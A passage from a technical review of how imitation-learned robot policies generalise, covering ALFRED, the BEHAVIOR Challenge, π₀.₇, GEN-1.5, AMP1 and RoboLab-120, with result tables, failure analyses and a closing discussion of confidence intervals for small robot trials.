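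Cloning has the same weakness, because an expert who recognises everything never demonstrates what to do after a wrong guess. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) therefore hid information from the demonstrators in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. In two maze games, people saw only the area around their character. In a task with a real robot, they fitted a peg into a hole whose shape was masked in the camera images. Both restrictions made them explore. The policies were still trained on the full images, and they did significantly better on new mazes and new shapes than policies cloned from fully informed people.

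In Zisselman and colleagues' bound, the term for unfamiliar tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is how much information about the specific task the demonstrator's decisions draw on and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter halves this term, as does demonstrating four times as many tasks. The bound also includes a penalty for demonstrations that are worse than the best possible behaviour. They argue that this penalty is typically zero when only success counts. It would matter if a wrong attempt could break the peg.

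This may explain why demonstrators that explore did not help SPOC. Zisselman and colleagues used 200 training levels in each game, while SPOC's comparison used 10,000 houses. If I were the same, the term would be about seven times smaller with 10,000 tasks than with 200, leaving little for exploration to improve. Ehsani and colleagues cite earlier work with 120 training scenes in which demonstrators that explore did help. The tasks and demonstrators differed too much for a proper test, but the pattern suggests that demonstrations of search help most when there are few training environments.

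### Goals that no demonstration covered

A new goal adds uncertainty even when everything is in view. Suppose a robot that has never used a dishwasher has to put a mug in one. Its training doesn't determine how the door opens or which rack is for mugs. A sensible policy would try the most likely handle, check whether the door moved, and try something else if it didn't. Agents in BabyAI-XGen may have used feedback to search in a similar way. People who demonstrate tasks in their own kitchens rarely search this way, so a cloned policy may keep pulling the wrong handle.

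Trying alternatives works only if the robot can tell whether an attempt succeeded. For a new goal described in words, the robot must judge whether the description is now true, which behavioural cloning doesn't teach. Trying alternatives also requires mistakes to be reversible, as they are in Swamy and colleagues' analysis. Opening the wrong cupboard wastes a few seconds, but a robot that tries putting a wooden bowl in the dishwasher may ruin the bowl.

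New goals also change what an agent needs to remember. The smallest memory sufficient to reproduce an expert's behaviour omits everything the expert's tasks never required. If the demonstrations involve only bowls, a policy with such a memory can pass a mug in an open cupboard without recording its location. When later asked for the mug, the robot has to search for it. HALO's complete record would still contain the image of the mug, but HALO learned from the demonstrated tasks which images are relevant, and Shah and colleagues did not test it with goals outside those tasks.

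## Results in simulated households

Household benchmarks combine difficulties that most of the tests described so far isolate. The agent has to find objects, follow an instruction, complete several subgoals in order and cope with its own mistakes. Scores have risen a great deal since 2019, but most of these benchmarks change the room or the starting positions and keep the sequence of subgoals the same.

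### ALFRED

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is an influential benchmark with 25,743 written instructions and 8,055 demonstrations in 120 simulated rooms. Each instruction has a goal, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker, and a list of steps. The agent has a first-person view and 13 possible actions, including turning, picking up and slicing. To pick something up, it marks the object in the image and the simulator completes the action, so the agent never has to control a gripper.

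The demonstrations average 50 actions and come from a planning program that had access to the location of every object. The program never had to search, so an agent that copies it faces the imitation gap described earlier. Some actions are also irreversible, which makes DAgger hard to apply. If the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge and the agent slices the only apple, no expert could tell it how to recover.

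ALFRED tests agents separately in rooms from training and in eight new rooms, which have different layouts and contain familiar kinds of objects that look different. The best 2019 baseline completed 4.0% of tasks in the training rooms and 0.4% in the new rooms. People completed 91% of 100 sampled tasks in the new rooms.

Partial credit made the baseline look slightly better than it was. The baseline met 7.0% of the goal conditions in unseen rooms, but a version given no instructions met 6.6%, partly by using familiar objects in the usual ways.

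### Maps and separate planners

The next systems improved mainly in seen rooms. The table gives success rates in percent from a comparison by Blukis, Paxton and colleagues (2021) in *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution*. HLSM is their own system.

| System | Receives the list of steps | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | Yes | 4.0 | 0.4 |
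| E.T., with synthetic data | Yes | 38.4 | 8.6 |
| ABP | Yes | 44.6 | 15.4 |
| LAV | No | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| HiTUT | No | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| HLSM | No | 29.9 | 20.3 |

HLSM builds a *semantic map*, a three-dimensional record of which kinds of object are where:

1. Neural networks estimate the distance and the kind of object at each pixel of the camera image.
2. The system adds these estimates to a grid of 25-centimetre cubes, which keeps what the agent saw earlier.
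3. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal, such as opening the safe, from the instruction, the map and the earlier subgoals.
4. A low-level controller finds the object on the map, or explores until it appears there, then moves the agent to it and acts.

Once the map is correct, the same procedure for reaching a fridge works in any kitchen. LAV also divides tasks into subgoals and estimates distances and object types, but it has no map. Its success rate in unseen rooms was less than a third of HLSM's. The systems differ in other ways too, so the map may not explain the whole gap.

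To find out why HLSM did worse in new rooms, Blukis and colleagues replaced its estimates of distance and object type with the true values. On validation tasks, success rose from 29.6% to 40.7% in seen rooms and from 18.3% to 40.2% in unseen ones. The gap between seen and unseen rooms fell from 11.3 percentage points to 0.5, so errors in perception caused nearly all of it. True object types mattered much more than true distances.

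About 60% of tasks still failed when the agent had perfect perception. Blukis and colleagues list the main causes of failure in unseen rooms but not how often each occurred. Besides perception errors, the causes include failing to search inside cabinets, standing in the way of a door the agent had to open, pursuing wrong subgoals, and being unable to backtrack. By 2022, leading systems completed about 40% of tasks in seen rooms and 36% in unseen ones, so the gap between seen and unseen rooms had become small compared with the share of tasks that failed in both.

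### Holding out whole types of task

Corona, Fried and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* that every sequence of subgoals in ALFRED's standard tests, such as go, pick up, go, put down, also occurs in its training data. The standard tests therefore measure generalisation to new rooms and newly worded instructions, but not to new sequences.

HLSM's results suggest that an agent can choose most of its subgoals from the instruction and the number of subgoals so far. When Blukis and colleagues hid the earlier subgoals from the high-level policy and gave it only their number, success in unseen rooms fell from 18.3% to 16.6%. When they instead hid the room's contents from the part that chooses the type of subgoal and kind of object, success was 18.9%. Removing the instruction reduced success to 0.2%.

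Corona and colleagues excluded two of ALFRED's seven task types from training and tested on them. One requires putting two objects in the same place, and the other stacking an object on a base such as a plate and then moving both. All the parts of these tasks occur in training, but usually in different orders.

One study compared a single network with a modular one that has a separate module for each of eight types of subgoal, such as going somewhere, picking something up or heating it. A controller divides the written steps into segments and chooses a module for each. On validation data, the controller predicted the whole sequence of subgoal types correctly 96% of the time.

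Each cell gives two success rates in percent, first for the single network, then for the modular one. The single-subgoal scores are averages over the subgoal types that were common in each test, so they are not fully comparable between rows. The last column gives the share of subgoals completed when the agent had to do the whole task.

| Test | Single subgoals | Subgoals in whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
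| Familiar task types, seen rooms | 69 / 68 | 10.9 / 9.1 |
| Familiar task types, unseen rooms | 46 / 57 | 7.1 / 7.0 |
| Two objects, seen rooms | 29 / 37 | 1.3 / 1.5 |
| Two objects, unseen rooms | 13 / 24 | 0 / 0 |
| Stacking, seen rooms | 32 / 35 | 1.3 / 1.5 |
| Stacking, unseen rooms | 17 / 19 | 0 / 0 |

Modules raised the average success rate on single subgoals in unseen rooms from 46% to 57%, but did not help with whole tasks. Most of the gain came from cleaning, which rose from 28% to 67%, and from switching things on or off, which rose from 42% to 73%. Navigation fell from 23% to 14%. The average gives every type of subgoal equal weight, but navigation accounts for half the subgoals in the simplest tasks, which consist of two trips, one grasp and one placement.

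Scoring subgoals one at a time also hides failures. To test whether an agent can put a mug in the sink, the evaluator first moves the agent along the expert's path until it is standing at the sink with the mug in its hand. The agent gets credit for the last step even if it could never have found the mug. Every subgoal also starts from the state the expert would have started from, so the test leaves out the unfamiliar handover states that the agent's own actions would produce. The failure rates here were not small, and even small ones compound over a whole task, as in the earlier arithmetic for subgoal hierarchies.

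The scores for whole tasks are also hard to interpret, because most attempts probably failed before the agent reached the new part of the sequence. In the two-object test in seen rooms, navigation succeeded about 13% to 18% of the time. If each attempt ended at the first failed subgoal, agents with these success rates would complete on average about 2% to 3% of a task's eight subgoals.

The single-subgoal scores are better evidence that new sequences caused difficulty. In seen rooms, the single network's navigation succeeded 52% of the time in familiar task types and 18% in the two-object tasks. But part of that drop may come from harder tasks or less training data. HLSM, which trained on all seven types, completed 57.0% of ordinary pick-and-place tasks in seen rooms, 34.7% of two-object tasks and 13.0% of stacking tasks. Comparing the single network with the same network trained on the held-out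 types would show how much of the drop the new sequences caused.

The test of composition would be cleaner still if the agents had perfect perception. Corona and colleagues' agents had to recognise objects as well as handle new sequences, and Blukis and colleagues tested perfect perception only on familiar types of task.

### BEHAVIOR in 2025 and 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is an annual competition in which a simulated robot does household tasks such as putting away groceries or cooking bacon. The standard robot has a wheeled base and two arms, and unlike an ALFRED agent, it has to control every grasp. The 2025 competition had 50 tasks in three houses. The 2026 competition kept those tasks and added 50 more, with seven houses in all. People demonstrated each task 200 times by remote control, and each demonstration took about six minutes on average.

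The main measure is the Q-score, the average share of goal conditions that hold at the end of an episode. The next table gives results on private test instances. The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 figures come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes the second-placed system.

| Entry | Tasks | Q-score | Tasks fully completed (%) |
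|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4 |
| 2025, second | 50 | 0.251 | 11.4 |
| 2026, first | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2 |
| 2026, second | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2 |
| 2026, third | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6 |
| 2026, fourth | 100 | 0.498 | 32.0 |

Easier new tasks do not explain the improvement. On public instances of the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues' system had a Q-score of 0.588 and completed 38.1% of tasks, even though the time limit had fallen from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. Some progress came soon after the first competition. *Openpi Comet* (2025), which describes that year's second-placed system, reports a later score of 0.345 on validation instances.

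Public scores may overstate performance. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.641 on the public instances for a system called A²-MEAS. The entry with that name scored 0.498 on the private instances and came fourth. The published system may be newer than the entry, but the gap could also arise from choosing models by their public scores, which can inflate those scores. The system built by He and colleagues scored about the same on both sets.

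Partial credit can also hide failures to finish. When sorting vegetables, the system met about 71% of the goal conditions but completed the task in only one of 30 attempts. It always succeeded at picking up trash and storing honey, but never met any of the conditions for cleaning a trumpet.

### Familiar tasks from new starting positions

According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, instances of a task differ only in the objects' initial states and the robot's initial pose. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes that year's winning entry, notes that the evaluation includes no unseen object categories or entirely new tasks and does not test whether the robot understands language goals. A policy can therefore do well with a fixed routine for each task, as long as it adjusts to where the objects and the robot start.

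Several entries take advantage of this. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next entry by the 2025 winners, whose policy receives a learned code for each task instead of an instruction. Someone would have to choose or train a new code before the policy could be asked to do a 101st task.

He and colleagues gave their policy instructions, but also another way to distinguish tasks. They divided the 100 tasks into 17 groups and trained a separate set of added weights for each. No group contains two tasks that start in the same room of the same house, which required 17 groups because 17 tasks start in one kitchen. The starting room therefore determines the task within a group, as in the LIBERO suites where a policy can succeed without using its instruction. With these weights, the share of fully completed tasks rose from 21.3% to 26.9%, though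 the extra training and data may account for some of the gain.

The policy also receives an estimate of how far the task has progressed. When He and colleagues replaced this estimate with a clock that advanced at a fixed rate, full success fell only from 26.9% to 25.2%. HLSM can similarly choose subgoals from a count of earlier steps, although He and colleagues' policy could also infer its progress from recent images.

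Even a change in an object's starting position can make a routine fail. Larchenko et al.'s Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new test instances, the bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in any demonstration. The other three instances also failed, so the lower shelf cannot fully explain the zero score. The system from He et al. averaged about 0.45 on the same task.

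Their results also varied a lot between attempts. When they took the best result for each instance from all their earlier evaluations, 79.5% of instances were fully solved, compared with about 41% for a single configuration. Some of those successes were probably luck, but they show that many failures were not due to a complete lack of the necessary skill.

### Why robots fail in BEHAVIOR

In 2025, the winning team labelled failures in 15 of the 50 tasks. Clumsy grasping and releasing caused about a third of these failures, followed by steps in the wrong order and confused behaviour that probably came from unfamiliar states. Navigation was rarely a problem, because the destinations were the same as in the demonstrations. Randomness in the robot's actions worked surprisingly well when it had to search, but sometimes sent it over the same area repeatedly.

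Larchenko and colleagues later compared ten tasks they had labelled in both years. Full success rose from 20% to 36%. The table shows the number of failed episodes due to each cause. An episode with several causes is divided equally among them.

| Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy grasping or placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Wrong order of steps | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

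Assuming ten episodes per task, clumsiness would account for 37% of failures in 2025 and 50% in 2026. This share can rise without the robot becoming clumsier, because robots that no longer fail early reach more of the difficult grasps. The reviewers also saw better recovery from mistakes.

Many of the ordering errors in 2025 came from the demonstration data. Operators had often kept moving after finishing a task, and the policy learned from these recordings to stop working too early. In 2026 the team trimmed the recordings to end when the task succeeded. The improvement in ordering may therefore come more from cleaner demonstrations than from better planning, though the team also changed how it divided tasks into stages.

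Some ordering errors remained even when the policy correctly estimated the current stage. When packing books, it sometimes tried to pick them up before positioning the storage box. In other tasks, a skipped step left the robot facing a closed fridge with both hands full, a handover state that no demonstration covers.

The demonstrations also contain few recoveries from mistakes. If an operator failed at a step, the simulator reset to the start of that step, so the recordings show almost only successes. In 2025, policies often got stuck after closing the gripper on empty air. A hand-written rule that reopened the gripper roughly doubled success in some tasks where this was common.

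Training on corrections had less certain benefits. Scripted recoveries raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. In the task of setting up a coffee station, human corrections raised the Q-score from 0.267 to 0.367, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Agents fail for different reasons on ALFRED and BEHAVIOR, partly because the benchmarks simplify different parts of the problem. In ALFRED, the simulator carries out grasps but the rooms are new, so many failures come from perception and search. In BEHAVIOR, the houses are familiar but the robot has to do the grasping itself, so poor dexterity is the main cause of failure. A robot in a real, unfamiliar kitchen would face both sets of problems.

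### Language models that practise a task

Larchenko and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks, in which it controlled the robot by writing short programs. The model first practised on training instances, where it could study human demonstrations, restore saved scenes and check which goal conditions were met. During the test, it had only its record of that practice and the permitted camera and robot data.

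Astra averaged a Q-score of 0.639 on these tasks, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The comparison is biased towards Astra because the team chose tasks on which the policy was weak and, in many cases, on which Astra had already done better. Astra succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts at new layouts of tasks it had practised. Its main difficulty was precise movement, especially pouring. A typical episode took 17 times as long as it would in real time and cost tens of dollars.

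In a separate test cited by He and colleagues, Astra attempted each of the 100 tasks once, with notes prepared from demonstrations, and fully completed 37%. One hundred attempts are too few to clearly distinguish this from their own system's 41%.

*RoboHarness* (2026) used a smaller language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a hand-written prompt for each task. It beat the 2025 winner at picking up trash (0.87 against 0.67) but did worse at turning on a radio (0.40 against 0.60). Its average over ten tasks was 0.445, while He and colleagues' trained system averaged about 0.63 on the same tasks under somewhat different conditions.

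These agents can read a new goal, so they could in principle attempt a task that nobody has demonstrated. But all three tests used tasks for which the agent had practised, studied demonstrations or received a tailored prompt.

### Which tests include new combinations

Of the household tests described here, only Corona and colleagues' held-out task types require new sequences of subgoals:

| Test | Rooms | Objects | Sequences of subgoals |
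|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED, seen rooms | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| ALFRED, unseen rooms | New | Familiar kinds, new appearance | Familiar |
| Held-out task types, seen rooms | Familiar | Familiar | New |
| Held-out task types, unseen rooms | New | Familiar kinds, new appearance | New |
| BEHAVIOR, both years | Familiar | Familiar kinds, new positions | Mostly familiar |

BEHAVIOR's data would allow a similar test. When Larchenko and colleagues extended their policy from 50 tasks to 100, they initialised the code for freezing fruit from the codes for freezing pies, clearing food into a fridge and storing food, then trained the policy on demonstrations of the new task. Testing the policy before that training would show whether it could freeze fruit by combining what it had learned from the other three tasks. An instruction-following policy could be tested the same way, without initialising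 a code from other tasks, if its training excluded every demonstration of freezing fruit.

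## How far large pretrained robot models have moved the limits

In 2026, several companies tested robot models trained on recordings from many places and activities on tasks for which the companies had collected no demonstrations. These tests went further than most household benchmarks. The most detailed account is of π₀.₇, a VLA model that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026.

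### How π₀.₇ learns from mixed recordings

A very large dataset will include clumsy and failed attempts. If a third of the recordings show a neat fold and the rest a sloppy one, a policy that receives only the instruction "fold the shirt" minimises its loss by folding sloppily two-thirds of the time. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, add inputs that describe how the robot did the task as well as what the task was:

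- *Subtask text* gives the next step, such as "open the fridge door", alongside the overall task. A person or a separate high-level policy supplies it.
- *Subgoal images* show how the scene should soon look from the robot's cameras. An image generator with 14 billion parameters produces new ones whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds.
- *Episode labels* give the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment.
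- *History* consists of up to six frames from each camera, one second apart.

Training randomly leaves out parts of this input, so the policy can also run without them. Only a quarter of the training examples include subgoal images, because these make the problem much easier. With a picture of the near future, the policy only has to work out which movement connects two images.

When the robot is running, the labels are always set to a quality of 5, no mistakes and a faster pace than most of the recordings. The policy can therefore learn from poor attempts without imitating them by default. To test this, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse.

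### New rooms, reversed habits and an unfamiliar robot

People gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. π₀.₇ followed many more of these instructions than its predecessors, π₀.₅ and π₀.₆.

Two other tests reversed a pattern in the training data, a kind of request that most policies fail on LIBERO-PRO. In the recordings, robots cleared tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the first test swapped the two destinations. The recordings also showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way, and the second test required them to move it back. π₀.₇ made much more progress than the earlier models on both tests.

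Subgoal images were critical for the microwave task. Ai and colleagues credit the image generator's training on web data, which would make the generator less dependent on the habits in the robot recordings. However, four of the six points are for opening and closing doors, so a robot could score 67% without moving the food.

In the most striking test, π₀.₇ had to fold a shirt with two UR5e industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly a smaller two-armed one. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with subgoal images. Ten expert operators, who had folded shirts by remote control on the smaller robot but never on the UR5e, succeeded in 80.6% of 30 attempts. (80.6% of 30 is not a whole number, so one of these figures must be slightly off.) The operators had no practice runs, so the test compares π₀.₇ with experts' first attempts on the UR5e, not with what they could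 do after an hour's practice.

π₀.₇ also gripped the cloth from directly above, while operators of the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper. It was therefore not simply replaying recorded movements. Since the training data included other tasks on the UR5e, this is a test of systematicity, with a familiar robot and a familiar task in a new combination.

π₀.₇ could also do some short new tasks from an instruction alone, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. Ai and colleagues report that success often exceeds 90% on tasks seen in training, but falls in the 60–80% range on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot.

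### Coaching through longer tasks

Longer unseen tasks still fail when the robot gets a single command. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's web page announcing the model, reports that when the team asked the robot to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish it.

The robot did much better when a person coached it through steps such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel, where the earlier models made little progress even when coached. The low-level policy could already carry out the steps, so the robot's main problem was choosing the next one.

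The team then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that produces these instructions itself. It roughly matched the live coach on five tasks. Nobody had to control the arms to collect new demonstrations, but a person still has to know the right steps and coach each task several times. The tests covered only coached tasks, so they don't show whether the high-level policy could work out the steps for an appliance nobody had coached it to use.

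### What varied data contributes

Ai and colleagues tested whether the variety of the data matters by retraining their model without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest diversity of tasks. To control for the smaller dataset, they trained another model without a random 20%. On short unseen tasks, this control did significantly better than the model without the most diverse data. Both had the same amount of data, so the difference came from what the recordings contained.

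This agrees with the stitching experiments, where ten times as many recordings from the same demonstrators made little difference. But the most diverse data may also contain the tasks most similar to the test tasks. Removing only those tasks from the training data would show whether varied data makes a model better at recombining skills in general. The comparison also doesn't show how much network size matters, though larger networks helped some agents to stitch.

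### Learning from one demonstration, or none

GEN-1.5, which Generalist AI announced in August 2026, can attempt a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. The demonstration's sensor readings and movements go into the model's 30-second memory as if they had just happened. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model averaged 59% success over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) raised the average to 83%.

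These figures aren't directly comparable with those for π₀.₇, because a demonstration shows the robot how to grip and move, while an instruction states only the goal. Generalist AI says that skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those learned through further training.

GEN-1.5 can also join two demonstrations. Given one of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row, with connecting movements that neither demonstration contained. Generalist AI presents this as an example and gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the model can join demonstrations. In World Action Planner's tests, π₀.₅ almost stopped moving at similar gaps between tasks.

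Dream-1, released in October 2026, is a *world-action model*, which predicts future video as well as actions. *Zero-WAM* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because scaling up VLA models has not closed the gap on unseen tasks, and a model that can predict a correct video of a new task can work out the actions from it. The hard part is then predicting the video, which may be hardest during contact with objects, where the world models tested in *AnyGoal* made much larger errors.

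According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), Dream-1 can control unseen robots on unseen tasks in unseen places, if the robot has two arms with simple two-fingered grippers. The page shows runs from 12 partner sites, including folding a box in Seoul and stacking cubes in San Francisco, and up to five "picked" runs for each of 27 simulated robots. These selected successes show that the model can do these things, but not how often it fails.

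### Sound aims and failed movements

Independent benchmarks from 2025 gave a much less favourable picture of the models available then. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) trained or fine-tuned models on 18 simulated tasks and tested them on 23 others. Thirteen of the test tasks involved objects or movements from the training tasks, and the other ten involved neither. None of the existing models generalised effectively.

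In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a robot's ability to choose the right object separately from its ability to handle it. In 50 simulated tasks, they recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object ("intention"), whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task. Each cell in the table gives these three rates in percent. Both versions of π₀ start from a pretrained vision-language model and train on the same robot dataset, but only the first had also trained on Physical Intelligence's own robot data.

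| Model | Original tasks | Average over the whole suite |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ with broad robot pretraining | 99.0 / 77.8 / 47.6 | 84.5 / 54.4 / 30.4 |
| π₀ without it | 100 / 87.2 / 68.1 | 89.5 / 66.7 / 48.9 |
| Magma | 96.5 / 57.6 / 29.2 | 85.4 / 46.5 / 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 / 59.4 / 39.6 | 69.6 / 41.3 / 21.5 |
| Octo Base | 74.7 / 27.8 / 8.3 | 41.5 / 14.1 / 2.4 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that pretrained vision-language models give robots good intentions that don't reliably lead to successful movements. This is true of the new tasks, but their novelty explains only part of the gap. For π₀ with broad pretraining, the gap between intention and success was already 51 points on the original tasks, compared with 54 over the whole suite.

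The intention scores are also inflated, because many scenes contained only the object to move and its destination. When the instruction required common sense and the scene contained a distracting object, such as an orange beside the orange juice, that model's intention score fell to 38.9%. This helps reconcile the results with the earlier tests in which robots kept fetching the wrong object.

π₀ did better overall here without broad robot pretraining, and both versions dropped by similar amounts, 17 and 19 points, from the original tasks to the whole suite. π₀.₇'s advantage from varied data may therefore depend on labels that help the model use that data, as the laundry experiment suggests.

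### RoboLab-120

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting particular fruits on a plate. The policies had trained on real robots and never in this simulator, so they could not have memorised its scenes. π₀.₅ did best, with 28.0% success overall and 13.5% on complex tasks. Its partial credit on the complex tasks averaged 0.44 out of 1, so it often completed some steps before failing.

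Success also fell as tasks got longer, except that π₀.₅ succeeded about 20% of the time on tasks with seven subtasks but never on slightly shorter or longer ones. Most of the seven-subtask results came from a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, which repeats one easy movement. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the steps depend on one another.

By November 2026, scores had risen considerably. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) compares the best specialised robot models with AMP1, a system from Apple in which a general AI model controls the arm directly. The model examines camera images, writes and runs code to move the arm, and checks the result before its next move. It receives no demonstrations or ready-made grasping skills. The table gives success rates in percent, and a dash marks a score missing from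 these comparisons.

| System | Ordinary instructions | Vague instructions |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 5.0 | – |
| π₀.₅ | 28.0 | 15 |
| FLUX 3 Action, the best world-action model | 42.9 | 28.4 |
| Best VLA model | 49.2 | – |
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon | 85.6 | 84.0 |

On a real arm, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts at 12 tasks, compared with 49 for FLUX 3 Action and 30 for π₀.₅. When a bowl was too wide to grasp, AMP1 pushed it off the edge of a bin and onto the plate where it belonged. Part of AMP1's advantage came from the test procedure, because AMP1 could reset the arm after a collision and continue, while the same kind of error ended the other models' attempts. Without resets, it succeeded in 94 of 108.

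These results show that a robot doesn't need demonstrations to handle new goals when the objects are rigid and the movements fairly simple. The main drawback is speed. AMP1's successful attempts took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of reasoning, while FLUX 3 Action's took 44 seconds. RoboLab-120 has no cloth or cables, so it doesn't test skills such as π₀.₇'s shirt folding.

AMP1 did much worse on *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of 42 simulated tasks that also test memory, precision and long sequences. It succeeded 26.4% of the time using two arms and ordinary camera images, without depth measurements or camera calibration. After up to 48 practice attempts per task, with notes and code saved between attempts, it reached 84.1% on new layouts of the same tasks.

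### Whether an unseen task is really new

Physical Intelligence collected no demonstrations of loading an air fryer, but after a long search of its dataset, the team found two recordings of a robot closing one, as well as related data from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. These looked quite different from what the robot did in the test, which fits the idea that π₀.₇ combined pieces of its training data. However, the search could have missed other relevant recordings.

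Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine which tasks are truly unseen, because a related skill may appear under another label or incidentally within another task. They also argue that "remixing" familiar skills is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the practical benefit is the same either way, since users can ask for a task without collecting data for it.

That is reasonable for a user who wants one particular task done, but it matters for predicting what the robot will do next. A model that needs a very similar task in its data for each new one will fail on appliances nobody recorded, while a model that can build tasks from more general skills should cope with many of them.

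Generalist AI searched written descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes for activities similar to one of its tests, sweeping a block into a bowl. The robot could do this by lifting the block with a dustpan and tipping it in, and the team knew of no such use in the training data. A search like this can find only what the descriptions mention, so it could miss someone using a dustpan the same way in a scene labelled "clean the kitchen".

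Outside researchers have even less information about what a model was trained on. Fang and colleagues could not inspect the private data used to train π₀, so they counted an object as new if it was absent from the public dataset used for fine-tuning. The 23 tasks in the cross-task benchmark are new only relative to its 18 training tasks. Nobody outside the companies can fully search the training data of the general models behind AMP1 either.

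Developers know which robot made each recording, so they can check for folding data from the UR5e much more reliably than for anything resembling an air fryer, which makes the shirt test stronger evidence of a new combination. They can also ensure novelty by removing a chosen set of recordings and retraining, as in the diversity experiment, but this takes a lot of compute with models of this size.

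### What a few attempts can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds in a share p of n attempts, where n is often only 10 to 30 in physical tests. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, the Wilson interval, is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

APT succeeded in 13 of the 20 chained attempts described earlier, which gives p = 0.65 and an interval from 43% to 82%. The table shows the formula applied to this and other results.

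| Successes | Observed rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 0–16 |
| 13 of 20 | 65 | 43–82 |
| 18 of 20 | 90 | 70–97 |
| 9 of 9 | 100 | 70–100 |
| 24 of 30 | 80 | 63–90 |
| 49 of 108 | 45 | 36–55 |
| 104 of 108 | 96 | 91–99 |

Small tests can still reveal large differences. APT's 13 successes are clearly better than π₀.₅'s none in 20, and AMP1's lead on the real arm is far too large to be chance. But a robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at familiar tasks and 13 of 20 at new ones may not have a generalisation gap. Researchers would need about 330 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 65% and 75%.

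The shirt-folding result is uncertain for the same reason. If π₀.₇'s 80% also came from 30 attempts, the data would be compatible with the robot being about 20 points better or worse than the operators. The operators' 30 attempts also came from ten people making three each. Attempts by the same person tend to be alike, so these provide less information than 30 attempts by different people.

Yang and colleagues ran each RoboLab-120 task ten times and warn that, with so few runs, a success rate near 50% on a single task is accurate only to within about 30 percentage points. They recommend running a task at least 100 times before drawing conclusions about it. Averages over all 120 tasks are much more precise.

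More attempts at the same tasks do little to show how a robot would handle other tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues give an interval of 83.5% to 87.5% for AMP1's 85.6% success rate, which is about what 1,200 independent attempts would give. If every attempt at a given task had the same outcome, there would be only 120 independent results, one per task, and the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points instead of 2. Similarly, GEN-1.5's average over ten tasks is a rough guide to how it would do on an eleventh, however many times the robot attempted each of the ten.
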